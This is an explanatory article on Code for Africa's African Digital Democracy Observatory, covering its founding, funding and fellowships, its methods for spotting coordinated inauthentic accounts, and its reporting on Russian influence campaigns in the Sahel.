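# The African Digital Democracy Observatory (ADDO): Code for Africa's disinformation research network

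## What the observatory is, who founded it and who takes part

The African Digital Democracy Observatory (ADDO) is a network of African research and watchdog organisations that investigates disinformation and influence operations on the continent. Code for Africa (CfA), a non-profit network for civic technology and data journalism, founded it in 2020 with two US organisations, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the DT Institute. ADDO publishes investigations and gives small grants to researchers. More recently, training for newsrooms and research institutes has also carried its name. CfA leads the network, and CfA staff do much of the analysis published under ADDO's name.

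Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive. Misinformation can contain the same falsehood, but the person who shares it does so in error. Investigators can rarely observe intent, so they have to infer it from how people behave. The motive may be money as much as politics. *Shadow Wars* (Cheboi, 2023), a slide presentation by CfA's head of investigations, describes a trade in which strategists and paid influencers sell public attention to political clients.

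An influence operation is an organised effort by a state or other group to shift public opinion, often while hiding who is behind it. It can be foreign or domestic, and what it publishes can be true. For example, a government runs an influence operation when it secretly pays commentators to write accurate articles in its favour.

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) means accounts or pages working together while misleading people about who they are or who controls them. It requires both coordination and deception, so party supporters who openly agree to post the same slogan are not engaging in CIB.

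A sock puppet is an account that a person runs under a false identity, unlike a bot, which is run by software. According to Cheboi, some Kenyan operators keep their own stocks of sock puppets and reuse them for successive clients. Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is investigation using publicly available material, such as posts, images, web records and company registers. Its great advantage is that other people can check the conclusion against the same material, at least while the posts stay online or if someone has archived them.

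### Founders and name

According to *Transparency and trust* (Mwale et al., 2023), an ADDO report on Zambian newsrooms, the founders set up the network to coordinate their existing research on foreign disinformation and propaganda campaigns. This research at first covered 21 sub-Saharan countries.

CfA is the African partner and by far the most visible of the three. Code for Africa's *About Us* reports 115 staff, teams in more than 22 countries and non-profit registration in both South Africa and Kenya. Disinformation is only part of its work, which ranges from open data portals to air quality sensors. DFRLab is a research unit of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank on international affairs, and its analysts use digital evidence to follow events in governance, technology and security. It continued to work with CfA after 2020, and CfA contributed to its report *The Disinformation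 Landscape in West Africa and Beyond* (le Roux and Knight, 2023). The DT Institute is a US non-profit that runs development and governance programmes.

ADDO's own documents expand its initials in three ways, though all refer to the same network. Calls for applications use "African Digital Democracy Observatory". In the Zambia report, Mwale et al. use "African Data and Democracy Observatory" and ask readers to cite it by that name, but the report's cover has "African Data and Disinformation Observatory".

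### ADDO, iLAB, PesaCheck and CivicSignal

CfA runs several teams whose work overlaps with ADDO's, and people often confuse them. Suppose a post claims that a government has secretly sold a port to a foreign power. PesaCheck, CfA's fact-checking initiative, would check whether the claim is true. iLAB, its forensic investigation team, would investigate who is pushing the claim and whether the accounts behind it are working together. CivicSignal, which applies machine learning to media content, could track the story across news outlets and look up who owns them. ADDO is the network through which CfA and its partners might then publish the result. Civic Tech Field Guide's *African Digital Democracy Observatory* (2022), an entry in a directory of civic technology projects, lists ADDO as also the name of their publication on the blogging platform Medium.

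iLAB's analysts look for patterns across fact-checks rather than checking facts themselves, as *Battling Disinformation with Code for Africa* (Stempeck, 2023) explains, drawing on interviews with CfA staff in mid-2022. The stock of fact-checks was then growing by some 2,000 a year. CfA also funds and runs the African Fact-Checking Alliance, a separate network that had about 240 member newsrooms in 20 countries at the time. CfA's founder, Justin Arenstein, described ADDO to Stempeck as a body of academic and think-tank research institutes instead.

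These distinctions affect who should get credit for the research. The Zambia report has ADDO's name on its cover, but Mwale et al. state in their opening lines that CfA carried out the survey, and CivicSignal staff examined the newsrooms' websites. A reader who relied on the cover might think several independent organisations had agreed on a finding that came from one.

### Who takes part

Code for Africa's *Call for applications ADDO fellowships for research and media organisations* (2025) puts ADDO's membership at 15 organisations that do substantial research or investigations on Africa, and refers readers to ADDO's website for their names. CfA's published accounts name only the founders, which are CfA itself and two US organisations, DFRLab and the DT Institute. CfA still counted both US organisations among its partners in January 2023.

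Descriptions of the other participants vary. Mwale et al. call ADDO a voluntary network of independent civil society watchdogs. A few months earlier, Cheboi listed a more mixed group of partners: commercial due diligence and risk advisory companies, polling and survey institutes, specialist academics, human rights groups and watchdog media. According to Cheboi, ADDO was meant to get non-profit and for-profit organisations to pool resources and harmonise their methods.

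The commercial partners bring useful skills. Risk advisers know how to trace ownership through company records, and pollsters can measure what people believe, which can't be learned from counting posts. But risk advisers also have clients who may have a stake in which campaigns are exposed, so "independent watchdog" is a loose description of the whole group.

### From research grants to training

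The change in ADDO's work is clearest in its fellowships, which began as research grants in 2022. The first grants covered Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal and paid up to $15,000 each, according to I-79 Media's *Grants for research tackling disinformation in Africa*, a notice with a deadline of 10 June. ADDO wanted rapid research into influence operations linked to foreign states. The directory entry for the grants at Civic Tech Field Guide also mentions lobby groups. It attributes the scheme to a shortage of detailed evidence about disinformation campaigns in Africa, which left journalists and watchdogs unable to expose them early.

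A second, much wider round followed within weeks. Ogar (2022) announced it on 15 July in *African Digital Democracy Observatory (ADDO) Research Fellowship 2022 (up to $10,000)*. It covered 21 countries and offered $5,000 to $10,000 a project, with a final deadline of 15 October. The theme shifted to how disinformation and propaganda fed armed conflict and polarisation, and ADDO chose the countries accordingly. Vota (2022) explained in *Apply Now* that they included economic and political hubs, places with civil wars or insurgencies, and places from which someone might destabilise a neighbour. ADDO listed Mali, Somalia and Sudan, but also Ghana and Senegal.

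Applicants needed a record in the field. According to MySchoolGist's *ADDO Research Fellowship 2022*, ADDO would consider senior academics, early-career researchers with substantial published work, and journalists or OSINT researchers with a letter of support from their institution. Successful applicants could also get help from ADDO's forensic analysts and data scientists and use its machine-learning tools. In return, they had to publish their work in formats others could use, such as short reports of 500 to 1,000 words, infographics, or datasets and watchlists for newsrooms. According to Opportunities for Africans, a listings site, the grants were meant to help experts turn evidence they already had into public reports.

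By 2025, CfA was advertising eight six-month ADDO fellowships for research and media institutions in Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal, with GIZ, the German development agency, as a partner. Applicants needed only a year's experience and a recent publication. Those selected would receive what CfA called a "modest grant", along with technical training and one-to-one mentoring. CfA hoped each would build an in-house team to produce regular analyses of information manipulation in its country.

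Code for Africa published a second call under the same title for four three-month fellowships in Southern Africa, funded by Norway's foreign ministry. These fellows had to publish work on climate and LGBTQ+ issues. An earlier version of this call covered six countries and closed on 7 May. Code for Africa's later version covered sixteen and closed on 31 May, and it gave no reason for the change.

ADDO was buying reports in 2022, but in 2025 it was trying to create teams that could write them. It gave no reason for the change in its calls, but CfA's staff had argued for it three years earlier. Cheboi told Stempeck that when you show a newsroom a tool, "people forget about it in under two days." A fellowship works more like an apprenticeship. The fellow carries out several real investigations, forms habits and takes them back to the newsroom. Fellowships also suit an organisation that covers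 a continent and had about 90 full-time staff at the time, since local journalists already know the languages and the politics.

The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the newly trained team will stay together. The 2025 calls include no commitments beyond the fellowship, and an editor who loses the grant may well move those reporters back to daily news. A commissioned report would at least remain after the funding ended.

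### The Zambia report

ADDO also publishes research on subjects other than influence operations. For an April 2023 report, Mwale et al. examined whether Zambian newsrooms had clear policies on matters such as ownership, ethics and corrections, and whether the public could read them. Between January and March 2023, CfA studied 50 outlets chosen for their audience or online engagement. It surveyed editors and managers, held a roundtable with senior editors, and checked the outlets' websites for ten items, including a privacy policy and a list of editorial staff.

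Most outlets published little, and 30 of the 50 had no active website, only a Facebook presence. The investigative outlet Makanday did best, with eight of the ten items, and Diggers Newspaper had seven. No newsroom had a policy on artificial intelligence, although 57% of respondents said they used AI tools, for example to analyse images or write news bulletins.

Nine outlets said in the survey that they had a corrections page, but when the researchers checked the websites, they found none. This contradicts the report's summary, which lists 19 of the 50 websites as having contact and corrections pages. The finding in the body of the report seems more reliable because that section describes the actual check.

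The link to disinformation is what Mwale et al. call media capture, in which outside interests gain control over what a news organisation publishes. Editors at the roundtable said that low pay left journalists open to influence, and earlier CfA research had identified foreign training trips as one way that influence reaches Zambian newsrooms. Mwale et al. warned that whoever pays for training may expect something back. They recommended that newsrooms disclose all their funding and decide in advance whose training to refuse, which is awkward for a network that itself trains journalists with money from foreign governments.

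### Who pays, and whom the network investigates

Brown raises a sharper version of that problem in *The Control of Information*, a Substack newsletter hostile to the fact-checking industry, arguing that African organisations that depend on Western money examine Russia and China and leave Western governments alone. Brown also regards fact-checking as censorship, but the point about targets does not depend on that view. Even if every ADDO report is accurate, the network could still mislead its readers about who is trying to influence them if it never looked for French or American campaigns.

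CfA's own material gives the objection some support. In the part of the presentation on foreign interference, Cheboi spent about a dozen slides on activity in Russia's favour and a couple on China. European states are described as operators only once, in a remark that both European and Russian influence operations had exploited fear of jihadists to present their own forces as the good guys. CfA's investigators evidently knew of European campaigns. The imbalance may be due to Russia running far more operations in the countries they watched. Settling the question would require a count of campaigns by all foreign states from a source that did not share ADDO's funders or search terms.

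CfA staff told Stempeck in 2022 that they put an independence clause into every contract with a funder, so that CfA can publish research even when the results embarrass the funder. They said CfA also avoids funders with obvious agendas, "like certain governments". Stacy Ewah, a programme manager, added that a funder could not be allowed to act as editor.

The clause deals with funders who want to change or bury a finding. It does much less about the choice of subject, because a funder can help settle that before research starts. CfA develops projects with its partners, takes them to funders as a package and then passes on part of the money as grants. Norway's funding came with a requirement to cover climate and LGBTQ+ issues. This shows how grant terms can steer research without anyone editing it, though there is nothing sinister in the requirement. However, the published terms of the 2022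 grants referred to foreign states in general, so an applicant could have proposed investigating France or the United States.

CfA's promise to avoid funders with agendas is harder to accept as stated. In the same article, Stempeck lists the US State Department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) among organisations that had used CfA's research, some of them as partners. The list does not show that either paid CfA. But foreign ministries pursue their countries' interests abroad, and in 2025 Norway's was openly funding ADDO fellowships. CfA's rule must therefore exclude some governments and admit others, and its staff did not say which. The 2022 grant notices from I-79 Media, MySchoolGist and Vota do not name a funder either. CfA's website lists Meta, the World Bank, GIZ and the French development agency AFD among its partners, but does not say how much each paid or for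 what. That is less than the full disclosure CfA's own researchers asked of Zambian newsrooms.

### Activity since 2024

The public record gives no firm date for ADDO's latest investigation. ADDO had published research on African Initiative, a Russian news service, by 12 August 2024, when DFRLab quoted the research in *Russia uses video games in Africa to spread anti-Western propaganda* (2024). The two fellowship calls of May 2025 are the last clearly dated activity under ADDO's name. CfA has since offered very similar training under the name of the African Academy for Open Source Investigation, a joint project of iLAB and other CfA teams. A notice at Opportunities for Africans, with a deadline of 15 November 2025, invited six journalists from Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal to apply.

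In January 2025 the US government froze most of its foreign aid, and it later dismantled USAID. Many organisations in this field lost money as a result, but it is not known whether ADDO did. CfA did not mention the cuts in its calls from that spring, and the backers it named were German and Norwegian. According to Opportunities for Africans, CfA also offered fellowships that year in a joint project with the European Partnership for Democracy, for monitors who would send early warnings to iLAB. European money was clearly reaching CfA in 2025, but without accounts for earlier years, outsiders cannot tell whether it replaced American money or had been there all along.

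## How its investigators identify coordinated accounts

ADDO largely uses iLAB's method. In an interview for DW Akademie's *Disinformation campaigns* (2021), Allan Cheboi, who led the team, reduced the work to three questions: whether the account is a bot, whether other accounts have amplified its posts in a coordinated way, and who is behind the activity. Public posts can often reveal automation or coordination, but rarely who is behind it.

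### From fact-checks to a finished report

iLAB starts an investigation with existing fact-checks, which Stempeck compares to dots on a map. An analyst can learn very little from a single false story about an electoral commission. But if fact-checkers have debunked twenty such stories in a fortnight, several with the same wording, the analyst may have found a campaign and can search for the repeated phrases.

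Analysts also need watchwords in the languages people use. For Kenya's 2022 election, CfA combined its own list of hateful terms with one from the national commission on ethnic cohesion, for a total of 169 words and phrases, according to CfA's *Online Election Monitoring in Kenya* (2022). The project tracked posts in English, Swahili and Sheng, the street language of young Kenyans, according to UN DCO's *Kenya*. CfA also compiled a watchlist of 15,980 candidates and other entities, only 6,199 of which were on social media. When content from influential accounts went viral, analysts received an alert by email or Slack. Someone still had to read the post, because a word list also flags posts that quote an insult or object to it.

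Investigators next gather posts in bulk. In mid-2022 iLAB was using CrowdTangle, Meta's tool for following public posts, along with the commercial services Meltwater and PrimerAI and CfA's own CivicSignal. In Code for Africa's *iLAB’s fight against disinfo in the era of new technologies* (2022), Cheboi complained that companies design social media monitoring tools for marketing and public relations. Marketers want to know how many people mentioned their brand, whereas investigators need to know whether one person is behind many of the accounts.

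To identify coordinated accounts, analysts map which accounts mention one another and which repeat or share one another's posts. They then work out which stories the connected accounts are pushing and which accounts drive those stories.

Machine learning helps mainly by sorting far more text than a team can read. Some programs estimate whether a post is positive or negative about its subject. Code for Africa's CivicSignal combines language-processing software with Media Cloud, a news database from MIT, but leaves the interpretation to human experts. There is good reason for this in Africa, which has more than 2,000 languages. In their review, *Machine learning approaches for detecting hate speech in African languages*, Gufu, Mbogho and Ombui found little research on such detection. CfA therefore relies on staff who live in the countries concerned to supply the watchwords.

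iLAB writes up the same research differently for different readers. Policymakers, humanitarian organisations and funders get the narratives and tactics. Meta wants specific posts and accounts that it can act on, while governments may want to know whom to punish. CfA employs editors with journalism backgrounds to make the analysts' drafts clear to laypeople. Cheboi told Stempeck that too many reports in this field dwell on how the researchers got their results. Spending less space on method makes sense in a report meant to persuade a minister, but CfA also wants partners to be able to verify its conclusions, and they need the method to do that.

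### Actors, behaviour and content

Cheboi names the "ABC model" as the framework for these investigations. Camille François, then chief innovation officer of the network analysis company Graphika, set it out in *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019). It separates three things that an investigator might establish about a campaign:

- Actors are the people or organisations who knowingly run a deceptive campaign and conceal their identity or purpose.
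- Behaviour covers the techniques that make a few people look like many, such as bots and paid engagement.
- Content is the material itself, which may be false, manipulated or hateful.

Content is the easiest to study, since anyone can read a post. Platforms can see much more of the behaviour than outsiders can, and they hold the account records that might identify an actor. One of François's examples shows that it can take years to get from the content to the actor. In September 2014, Twitter accounts spread news of a chemical disaster in Louisiana. Officials soon realised it was a hoax, and it later became clear that the accounts had coordinated to imitate a local panic. Platforms and the US government confirmed only years afterwards that the accounts belonged to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm.

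The distinction also matters when the content is legal or even true. In March 2019 Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines because the people behind them had coordinated through fake accounts, and said it had not acted on what they posted.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2020) published a later version, "ABCDE", which adds degree and effect. Degree is how widely the content spread and who it reached. Effect is what it did to them, which the original ABC leaves out altogether.

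### The attacks on Natasha Akpoti

A group of Twitter accounts spent much of 2022 abusing Natasha Akpoti, an opposition candidate for the Senate from Kogi state in Nigeria. The Nigerian outlet HumAngle investigated, with mentoring from a CfA training scheme, and Cheboi made the network graphs. The reporter Murtala Abdullahi worked with data on 7,944 tweets for the resulting article, *Trolls Behind Online Onslaught On Nigerian Politician, Natasha Akpoti*.

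The search was for tweets containing "Akpoti" and either "Natasha", "husband" or "Bello", the state governor's name. This would have caught news reports and messages of support as well as abuse, and missed any tweet that called her only Natasha. Cheboi then loaded the data into Gephi, a free program for drawing networks. In such a graph, each account is a point, and a line joins two accounts when one mentions or retweets the other. The program can place closely connected accounts near each other and give each cluster its own colour.

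The blue cluster contained most of the mentions. It consisted of what HumAngle called "ambulance chasers", who had joined a popular topic to get attention for something else, such as Peter Obi's presidential campaign, and were not part of the attack. An orange cluster contained accounts that had retweeted news outlets. HumAngle traced the organised abuse to two prominent accounts and at least 32 others that amplified them. The attack was therefore much smaller than the 7,944 tweets suggest.

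The graph could not show why the accounts were posting, so Abdullahi read the two accounts' profiles and posts. One had "Social Media strategist" in its profile and regularly promoted the governor. The other had advertised Twitter accounts with thousands of followers for sale. Abdullahi also compared the busiest periods with events offline. Traffic peaked in early November, when a court confirmed Akpoti's candidacy and she called for the governor to be questioned over alleged links to a terror suspect. Ordinary users also post more after such news, so the peak by itself is poor evidence of coordination. The 34 accounts are better evidence, especially as the same network later pushed a hashtag demanding her arrest.

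HumAngle therefore had plenty of evidence on content and behaviour, but much less on the actor. It described the operators as hired guns, which the trade in accounts makes plausible, but it did not document a payment or name a client. One operator claimed to be "just a concerned Nigerian", and the call to the governor's press secretary ended abruptly once HumAngle explained what it was researching.

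### TrollTracker

An investigation like that depends on the tweets still being available. *Troll Tracker* (Cheboi and Kiplangat, 2021) describes operators who start a campaign, wait for real users to take it up and then delete the original posts. This had happened with #PutSouthAfricansFirst, a hashtag in a South African campaign against foreigners. A Reddit group that monitored deletions could tell that a tweet had been deleted, but Twitter's data feed no longer supplied the text.

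CfA's answer was to copy the tweets first. It built TrollTracker with Code for All, an international network of civic technology groups, on the model of an earlier CfA tool that recorded Kenyan politicians' deleted tweets. It worked as follows:

1. An investigator put a suspicious account on a watchlist.
2. TrollTracker copied the account's existing tweets into a database, then used Twitter's live data feed to add new ones as they appeared.
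3. When the account deleted a tweet, a program called the "archive worker" marked the stored copy as deleted.
4. The copy then appeared on a dashboard, where registered users could search by keyword or filter by hashtag, theme, network and, for some tweets, location.

Researchers could also upload private watchlists. Cheboi and Kiplangat planned to add alerts and a map of accounts that deleted identical tweets, which would have let researchers find networks as well as preserve evidence.

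TrollTracker could only record accounts that someone already suspected. If a new sock puppet posted and deleted a message before anyone had added the account to a watchlist, the tool kept no copy. Deletion is also weak evidence of guilt, since people delete tweets because of typos or regret. The tool was most useful for showing what an account had posted, once investigators had another reason to look into it.

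### Five warning signs

In 2024 three iLAB analysts published a guide to help voters recognise coordinated campaigns, which also appeared as Daily Maverick's *Malicious actors*. They listed five signs:

- Several accounts publish similar posts at almost the same time.
- Accounts copy and paste the same text or links.
- An account's history is devoted to a single political agenda.
- Posts use flags, divisive hashtags or other signals of identity to make a campaign look like a spontaneous movement.
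- Accounts are fake or impersonate someone.

In the timing example, from Mali, a Facebook page shared an item headed "Russia asks Ecowas to discuss peace in the Sahel with the AES countries" at 22:57:34 on 17 January 2024. Six other pages posted the same item six seconds later, at 22:57:40. (Ecowas is the West African regional bloc, and the AES is the alliance of Sahel states that includes Mali.)

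iLAB did not publish a probability, but a rough calculation shows why chance is a poor explanation. Suppose that all six pages were certain to share the item within an hour of the first, each at a random moment and without reference to the others.

- Chance that any one page posts within the first six seconds: 6 ÷ 3,600, or 1 in 600.
- Chance that all six do: (1/600)⁶, or about 1 in 47 quadrillion.

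The answer depends heavily on the assumption. If all six were bound to post within a minute, the chance rises to (6/60)⁶, or one in a million, and an analyst who searches millions of posts should expect to find a few coincidences that unlikely. But it is hard to see why six independent pages would all have to post within a minute, late in the evening, so they were almost certainly connected.

The calculation does not show deception. A small publisher that owns seven pages can send one item to all of them with a single click, or schedule it in advance. Seven editors might also have an open agreement to share material. In either case, software could produce one post followed by six in the same second. Most of the seven pages were presented as news outlets or personal blogs, so the posting would be deceptive if they had a hidden common operator, but ordinary publishing if their shared owner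 was declared. iLAB did not name an operator, but it found that the same pages had boosted other posts about Russian-Malian cooperation, which strengthens the case for a lasting connection.

Repeated coincidences are stronger evidence of coordination than a single striking one. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies (2022) describes an earlier group of pro-Russian pages in Mali on which a third of posts came within 60 seconds of one another. Those pages had 140,000 followers, while the item from January 2024 received 1,936 views.

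The analysts illustrated copying with 13 Facebook posts from 23 November 2023 about Moïse Katumbi, a presidential candidate in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The posts claimed that a provincial government had obstructed Katumbi's donations to displaced people in North Kivu. People inside the country ran most of the accounts, and the posts drew 3,249 interactions, or about 250 each. This copying could also be innocent, because campaigns hand out text for supporters to paste. The analysts did not say whether the claim was false or whether the accounts hid any link to Katumbi, so the example shows little more than copying.

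An account's history can help distinguish between these possibilities. After Nigeria's 2023 election, two Facebook pages alleged that a "Google-backed" Russian hacker had targeted the electoral commission's database, and claimed that Peter Obi had won. Their earlier posts mixed disinformation with support for Biafra, the secessionist cause in the south-east. The record of disinformation is the more useful clue, because many sincere activists also post about one cause all day.

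Identity signals are the weakest of the five. The guide's example is #ZanuPfMustGo, which called for the removal of Zimbabwe's ruling party and became one of the opposition's main hashtags before the 2023 election. Genuine opponents of governments everywhere use slogans like this, so an analyst who counted the hashtag as evidence of manipulation would risk treating opposition itself as suspicious, which would benefit Zimbabwe's government.

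Impersonation, which iLAB found in Kenya in 2022, is the only one of the five signs that is deceptive in itself. The others are reasons to look further, and they are stronger evidence when they appear together.

### What coordination leaves unproved

EU DisinfoLab (2021), a Brussels research group, uses separate tests for coordination and for the authenticity of each account. Paid influencers can pass the authenticity test and still deceive, because they may post under their real names while concealing that a politician is paying them.

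Finding the sponsor is harder still, because knowing where a network's pages are run from narrows the search but does not show who directed them. The French broadcasters RFI and France 24 investigated a network that spread false stories about the military governments of the Sahel, in a report carried by Modern Ghana. Facebook's information placed most of the network's pages in Côte d'Ivoire, but a regional expert told the reporters there was no way to attribute the network with certainty.

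The 1,936 views and 3,249 interactions measure exposure and activity rather than effects, and some of the interactions may have come from the network's own accounts. To show that a campaign changed opinions, researchers would need something like repeated surveys of people who saw the posts and similar people who did not.

False accusations can also do damage, as an episode in South Africa showed. Helen Zille, a senior figure in the opposition Democratic Alliance, used the online service Twitter Audit, which classified about 650,000 of her 1.4 million followers as fake. She accused political opponents of running the accounts to destroy her online. The Economic Freedom Fighters, a rival party, replied that the Democratic Alliance had created them.

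DFRLab's *Third-party botspotting tool had South African politicians tilting at windmills* traced the figure for Zille's fake followers to an audit nearly six years old. The service had sampled at most 5,000 followers, about 0.35% of the total. Earlier research had found that it sampled the most recent followers instead of a random selection, and new followers are more likely to have new accounts. It also had no separate category for inactive accounts, so it could count people who rarely tweeted as fakes. When Zille paid for a new audit, the number of fakes fell to 49,500.

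Even an accurate count would not have supported either accusation, because a fake follower can belong to a friend, an enemy or a company that sells followers. Zille still promised to block all suspicious accounts. Many people protested that they tweeted anonymously because they feared reprisals. DFRLab linked people's readiness to see bots to a real scandal in 2016, when researchers exposed sock puppets defending the Guptas, a business family close to the president at the time. It advised combining several tools and frameworks, because no one can be certain whether an account is genuine without access to its operator.

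iLAB's use of human analysts and several kinds of evidence should make such crude errors less likely. But CfA has not published an error rate for its method, and its mistakes could cost more than a blocked account. If a government asks whom to punish and an analyst has mistaken a sincere activist for a sock puppet, the activist could end up in court.

### Working with less data

Much of this method developed when data was cheap. According to *The Data Transparency Crisis*, by NetLab UFRJ, a research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, academics could collect millions of tweets for free until February 2023, when Twitter, now X, began charging. Collecting the roughly 14.5 million posts used in one well-known study of false news would then have required a plan costing $42,500 a month. Under the pay-per-use prices X introduced in 2026, the posts would cost about $72,500, and the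 collection would exceed the limit of 2 million posts a month.

At those prices, about half a cent a post, 7,944 tweets about Akpoti would cost some $40, if the service let researchers search back far enough. Analysts can still afford small investigations when they know what to look for, but broad searches for unnoticed campaigns have become much harder to pay for. TrollTracker was especially exposed to the change because it had to copy everything its targets posted. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Track the trolls & sock-puppets poisoning our democracies* (2022) listed it as active in October 2022, four months before free access ended.

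Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open to academics and to non-profits whose core activities include research. This effectively excludes commercial newsrooms (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, *Meta has pulled the plug on CrowdTangle*, 2024). CfA may well qualify, but many of the journalists it trains would not. Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, called the library "a very good-faith effort" (Alabama Public Radio, 2024), while hundreds of researchers said it was not yet sufficient.

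By April 2026 the Meta Content Library covered public posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads and updates from WhatsApp channels, according to Meta, and access was free. Approved outside researchers could download posts from Facebook pages only if the pages had at least 15,000 followers or likes. For smaller pages, which are useful to anyone who wants to build a network cheaply, they had to do their deeper analysis inside a secure system. Bellingcat's *Meta Content Library*, a guide last updated in July 2025, put the usual wait for approval at two to four weeks and the longest at three to six months, by which time an election may be over. Since then Meta has handed the reviews to CASD, a French data centre.

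TikTok was a blind spot for iLAB in 2022, and NetLab reports that TikTok's research service admits only researchers based in the United States and Europe. Although DFRLab is American, its *TikTok accounts target West Africa with AI-generated content promoting Putin* (2024) covers only twelve accounts because the platform's search was so limited. Private WhatsApp and Telegram groups are even harder to investigate, since investigators see only the groups they can join.

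In December 2023, Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town, called on platforms to share election data, and in May 2025 it published guidelines on data access. Meanwhile, African researchers combine the data they can get. For Paradigm Initiative's *Africa Facing Down Disinformation* (2026), researchers in six West and Central African countries tracked accounts and keywords through the Phoenix platform. They also used interviews and focus groups, which, unlike a graph of retweets, can reveal what people thought of a story.

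CfA has also used evidence from outside social media. In March 2026 it investigated "Dr Manuel Godsin", a supposed geopolitical analyst whose articles had appeared in African newspapers. According to Vanguard's *AI 'expert' exposed* (2026), reverse-image searches of the author's photograph led CfA's analysts to a man in St Petersburg with a different career. The analysts searched library catalogues for Godsin's doctorate and books but found neither. The website of the institute that supposedly employed him gave its founding date as 2022, but the site's domain dated from 2025. The analysts then counted the outlets that had published the articles and compared the articles' dates with those of earlier Russian coverage.

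None of this required bulk data from a social media company, but the first lead came from OpenAI, which had found the persona in a ChatGPT account's activity and could read the user's prompts.

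## What it reported on Russian and Chinese influence campaigns

Much of ADDO's work on foreign influence concerns the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and led until his death in 2023. Between 2020 and 2023, soldiers seized power in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, all in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. The new rulers broke with France, the former colonial power, and turned to Russia. Wagner fighters had reached Mali by early 2022, and the last French troops left the country that August.

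### Films and food aid

By January 2023, ADDO had published two studies of how Russia promoted itself in Africa outside the news. "Video Stars" examined videos that glorified Wagner's mercenaries. According to Cheboi, who summarised both studies in *Shadow Wars*, the producers designed the videos as entertainment for people who avoid mainstream news, and coordinated accounts then spread them. The summary does not include the number of videos or the evidence for their intended audience.

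CfA gave firmer figures for one such clip in its contribution to the report by le Roux and Knight. The clip showed a supposed Wagner fighter escaping from jihadists in Mali. US and French flags appeared behind the insurgents' own to suggest that both countries supported them. About 23 pro-Russian Facebook accounts amplified the clip, and it had 1.8 million views by 14 June 2022. CfA traced the first post to Afrique Média, a pro-Russian channel.

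The most ambitious production was a feature film, *Tourist* ("Le Touriste" in French). Its hero is a Russian military instructor who defends civilians in the Central African Republic against Western-funded rebels. More than 10,000 people attended the premiere in a stadium in Bangui, the capital, in May 2021, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA, a US broadcaster. iLAB found that about 310 coordinated Facebook accounts amplified the French version over 24 hours. Cheboi said that it then went viral "organically" through ordinary users.

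The evidence linking the film to Prigozhin is good. Le Roux and Knight traced its rights to Aurum, a company in which Prigozhin held 49%. That does not show who ran the 310 accounts, and Cheboi did not explain how iLAB established that they were coordinated. Cheboi also gave no viewing figures from before and after the push, which would help show whether it had any effect. Only about 7% of people in the Central African Republic used the internet in January 2022, so the stadium screening may have mattered more there than Facebook did. The French version could reach a larger online audience in Côte d'Ivoire, where the figure was 36%.

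"Gift Horse" was about aid. The war in Ukraine had disrupted food and fuel exports, and Russia blamed Western sanctions for the resulting shortages in Africa. President Putin also blamed the West's pandemic response and environmental policies. Meanwhile, people in the Central African Republic were receiving donated food and fuel branded "From Russia with Love". Wagner communiqués often named Prigozhin as the donor. DFRLab had earlier seen the same approach in Sudan.

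Cheboi supported this with an article from a Central African news site, but gave no figures for the value of the aid or its effect on opinion. The donations were also closer to advertising than to the covert operations ADDO mostly investigates, because the donor wanted everyone to know who had paid.

### Pages, websites, influencers and rallies

Between November 2021 and June 2022, CfA mapped about 225 Facebook accounts that spread synchronised pro-Russian and anti-French posts across the Sahel. About 51% of the administrators were in Mali, 10% in France and just under 10% in Côte d'Ivoire. By January 2023, Cheboi was reporting the fastest growth in Burkina Faso and Côte d'Ivoire, and took this as a sign of where the operators were concentrating.

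The members of the French group were posting against France, so their location in France is not evidence of a French government operation. They may have been West African emigrants, but CfA did not say.

CfA thought the network looked like a franchise, in which local contractors followed a Russian model already used in Libya and Sudan. That would explain why administrators in several countries posted the same material, but they could also have been volunteers who followed the same Telegram channels. CfA did not publish contracts or payment records that would show which explanation is correct.

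The system Cheboi described extended beyond Facebook. Websites such as Maliweb and Bamada.net republished articles from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, often without attribution, so a reader could mistake them for local reporting. Small-scale influencers recorded live videos about regional events, and some of the videos got more than 500,000 views. Organisers also used social media to bring people to rallies, where they displayed Russian symbols such as the "Z" of the Ukraine war. Photographs of the crowds then supplied material for more posts. After a rally in Burkina Faso on 27 March 2022, accounts posted identical text calling for Côte d'Ivoire to be the next country to welcome Russia and Wagner.

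CfA also tested some of the material, including a video that purported to contain a telephone call in which Côte d'Ivoire's president and a former Malian prime minister, Boubou Cissé, plotted against Mali's military rulers. CfA used software to compare the voice with recordings of Cissé's speeches. The similarity was 78–82%, below the 85% that CfA required for a match, and CfA suggested that a machine might have simulated the voice. The score is a reason to doubt that Cissé was speaking, but a human impersonator or poor sound could also explain it.

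Attribution was harder when local politicians had their own reasons to run a campaign. Cheboi discussed incitement against UN peacekeepers in the Democratic Republic of Congo among the activities of pro-Russian networks, which combined foreign and domestic actors. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies later attributed the Congolese campaign to "pressure groups" recruited by politicians, without mentioning Russia in that passage.

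Facebook declined to remove coordinated networks in the Sahel, according to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Mapping Disinformation in Africa* (2022). The centre regarded this as neglect of Africa. That may be right, but Facebook may also have declined because its account records showed that real people ran the pages.

### Mali and Burkina Faso

DFRLab published two studies on 17 February 2022 that help distinguish organised activity from popular support. The first, *Pro-Russian Facebook assets in Mali coordinated support for Wagner Group, anti-democracy protests*, covered five pages with administrators in Mali, the group mentioned earlier for its near-simultaneous posts. Each new page published a coordinated post within hours of joining the group.

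The pages also shared telephone numbers. One number appeared on a page supporting the army and was the contact for an organisation that wanted to postpone Mali's elections. The same people, or close associates, therefore very likely ran the pages. But they had published the numbers so that the public could call about events such as a memorial for dead soldiers, which people running sock puppets do not usually do. The evidence fits a group of Malian activists at least as well as it fits a troll farm.

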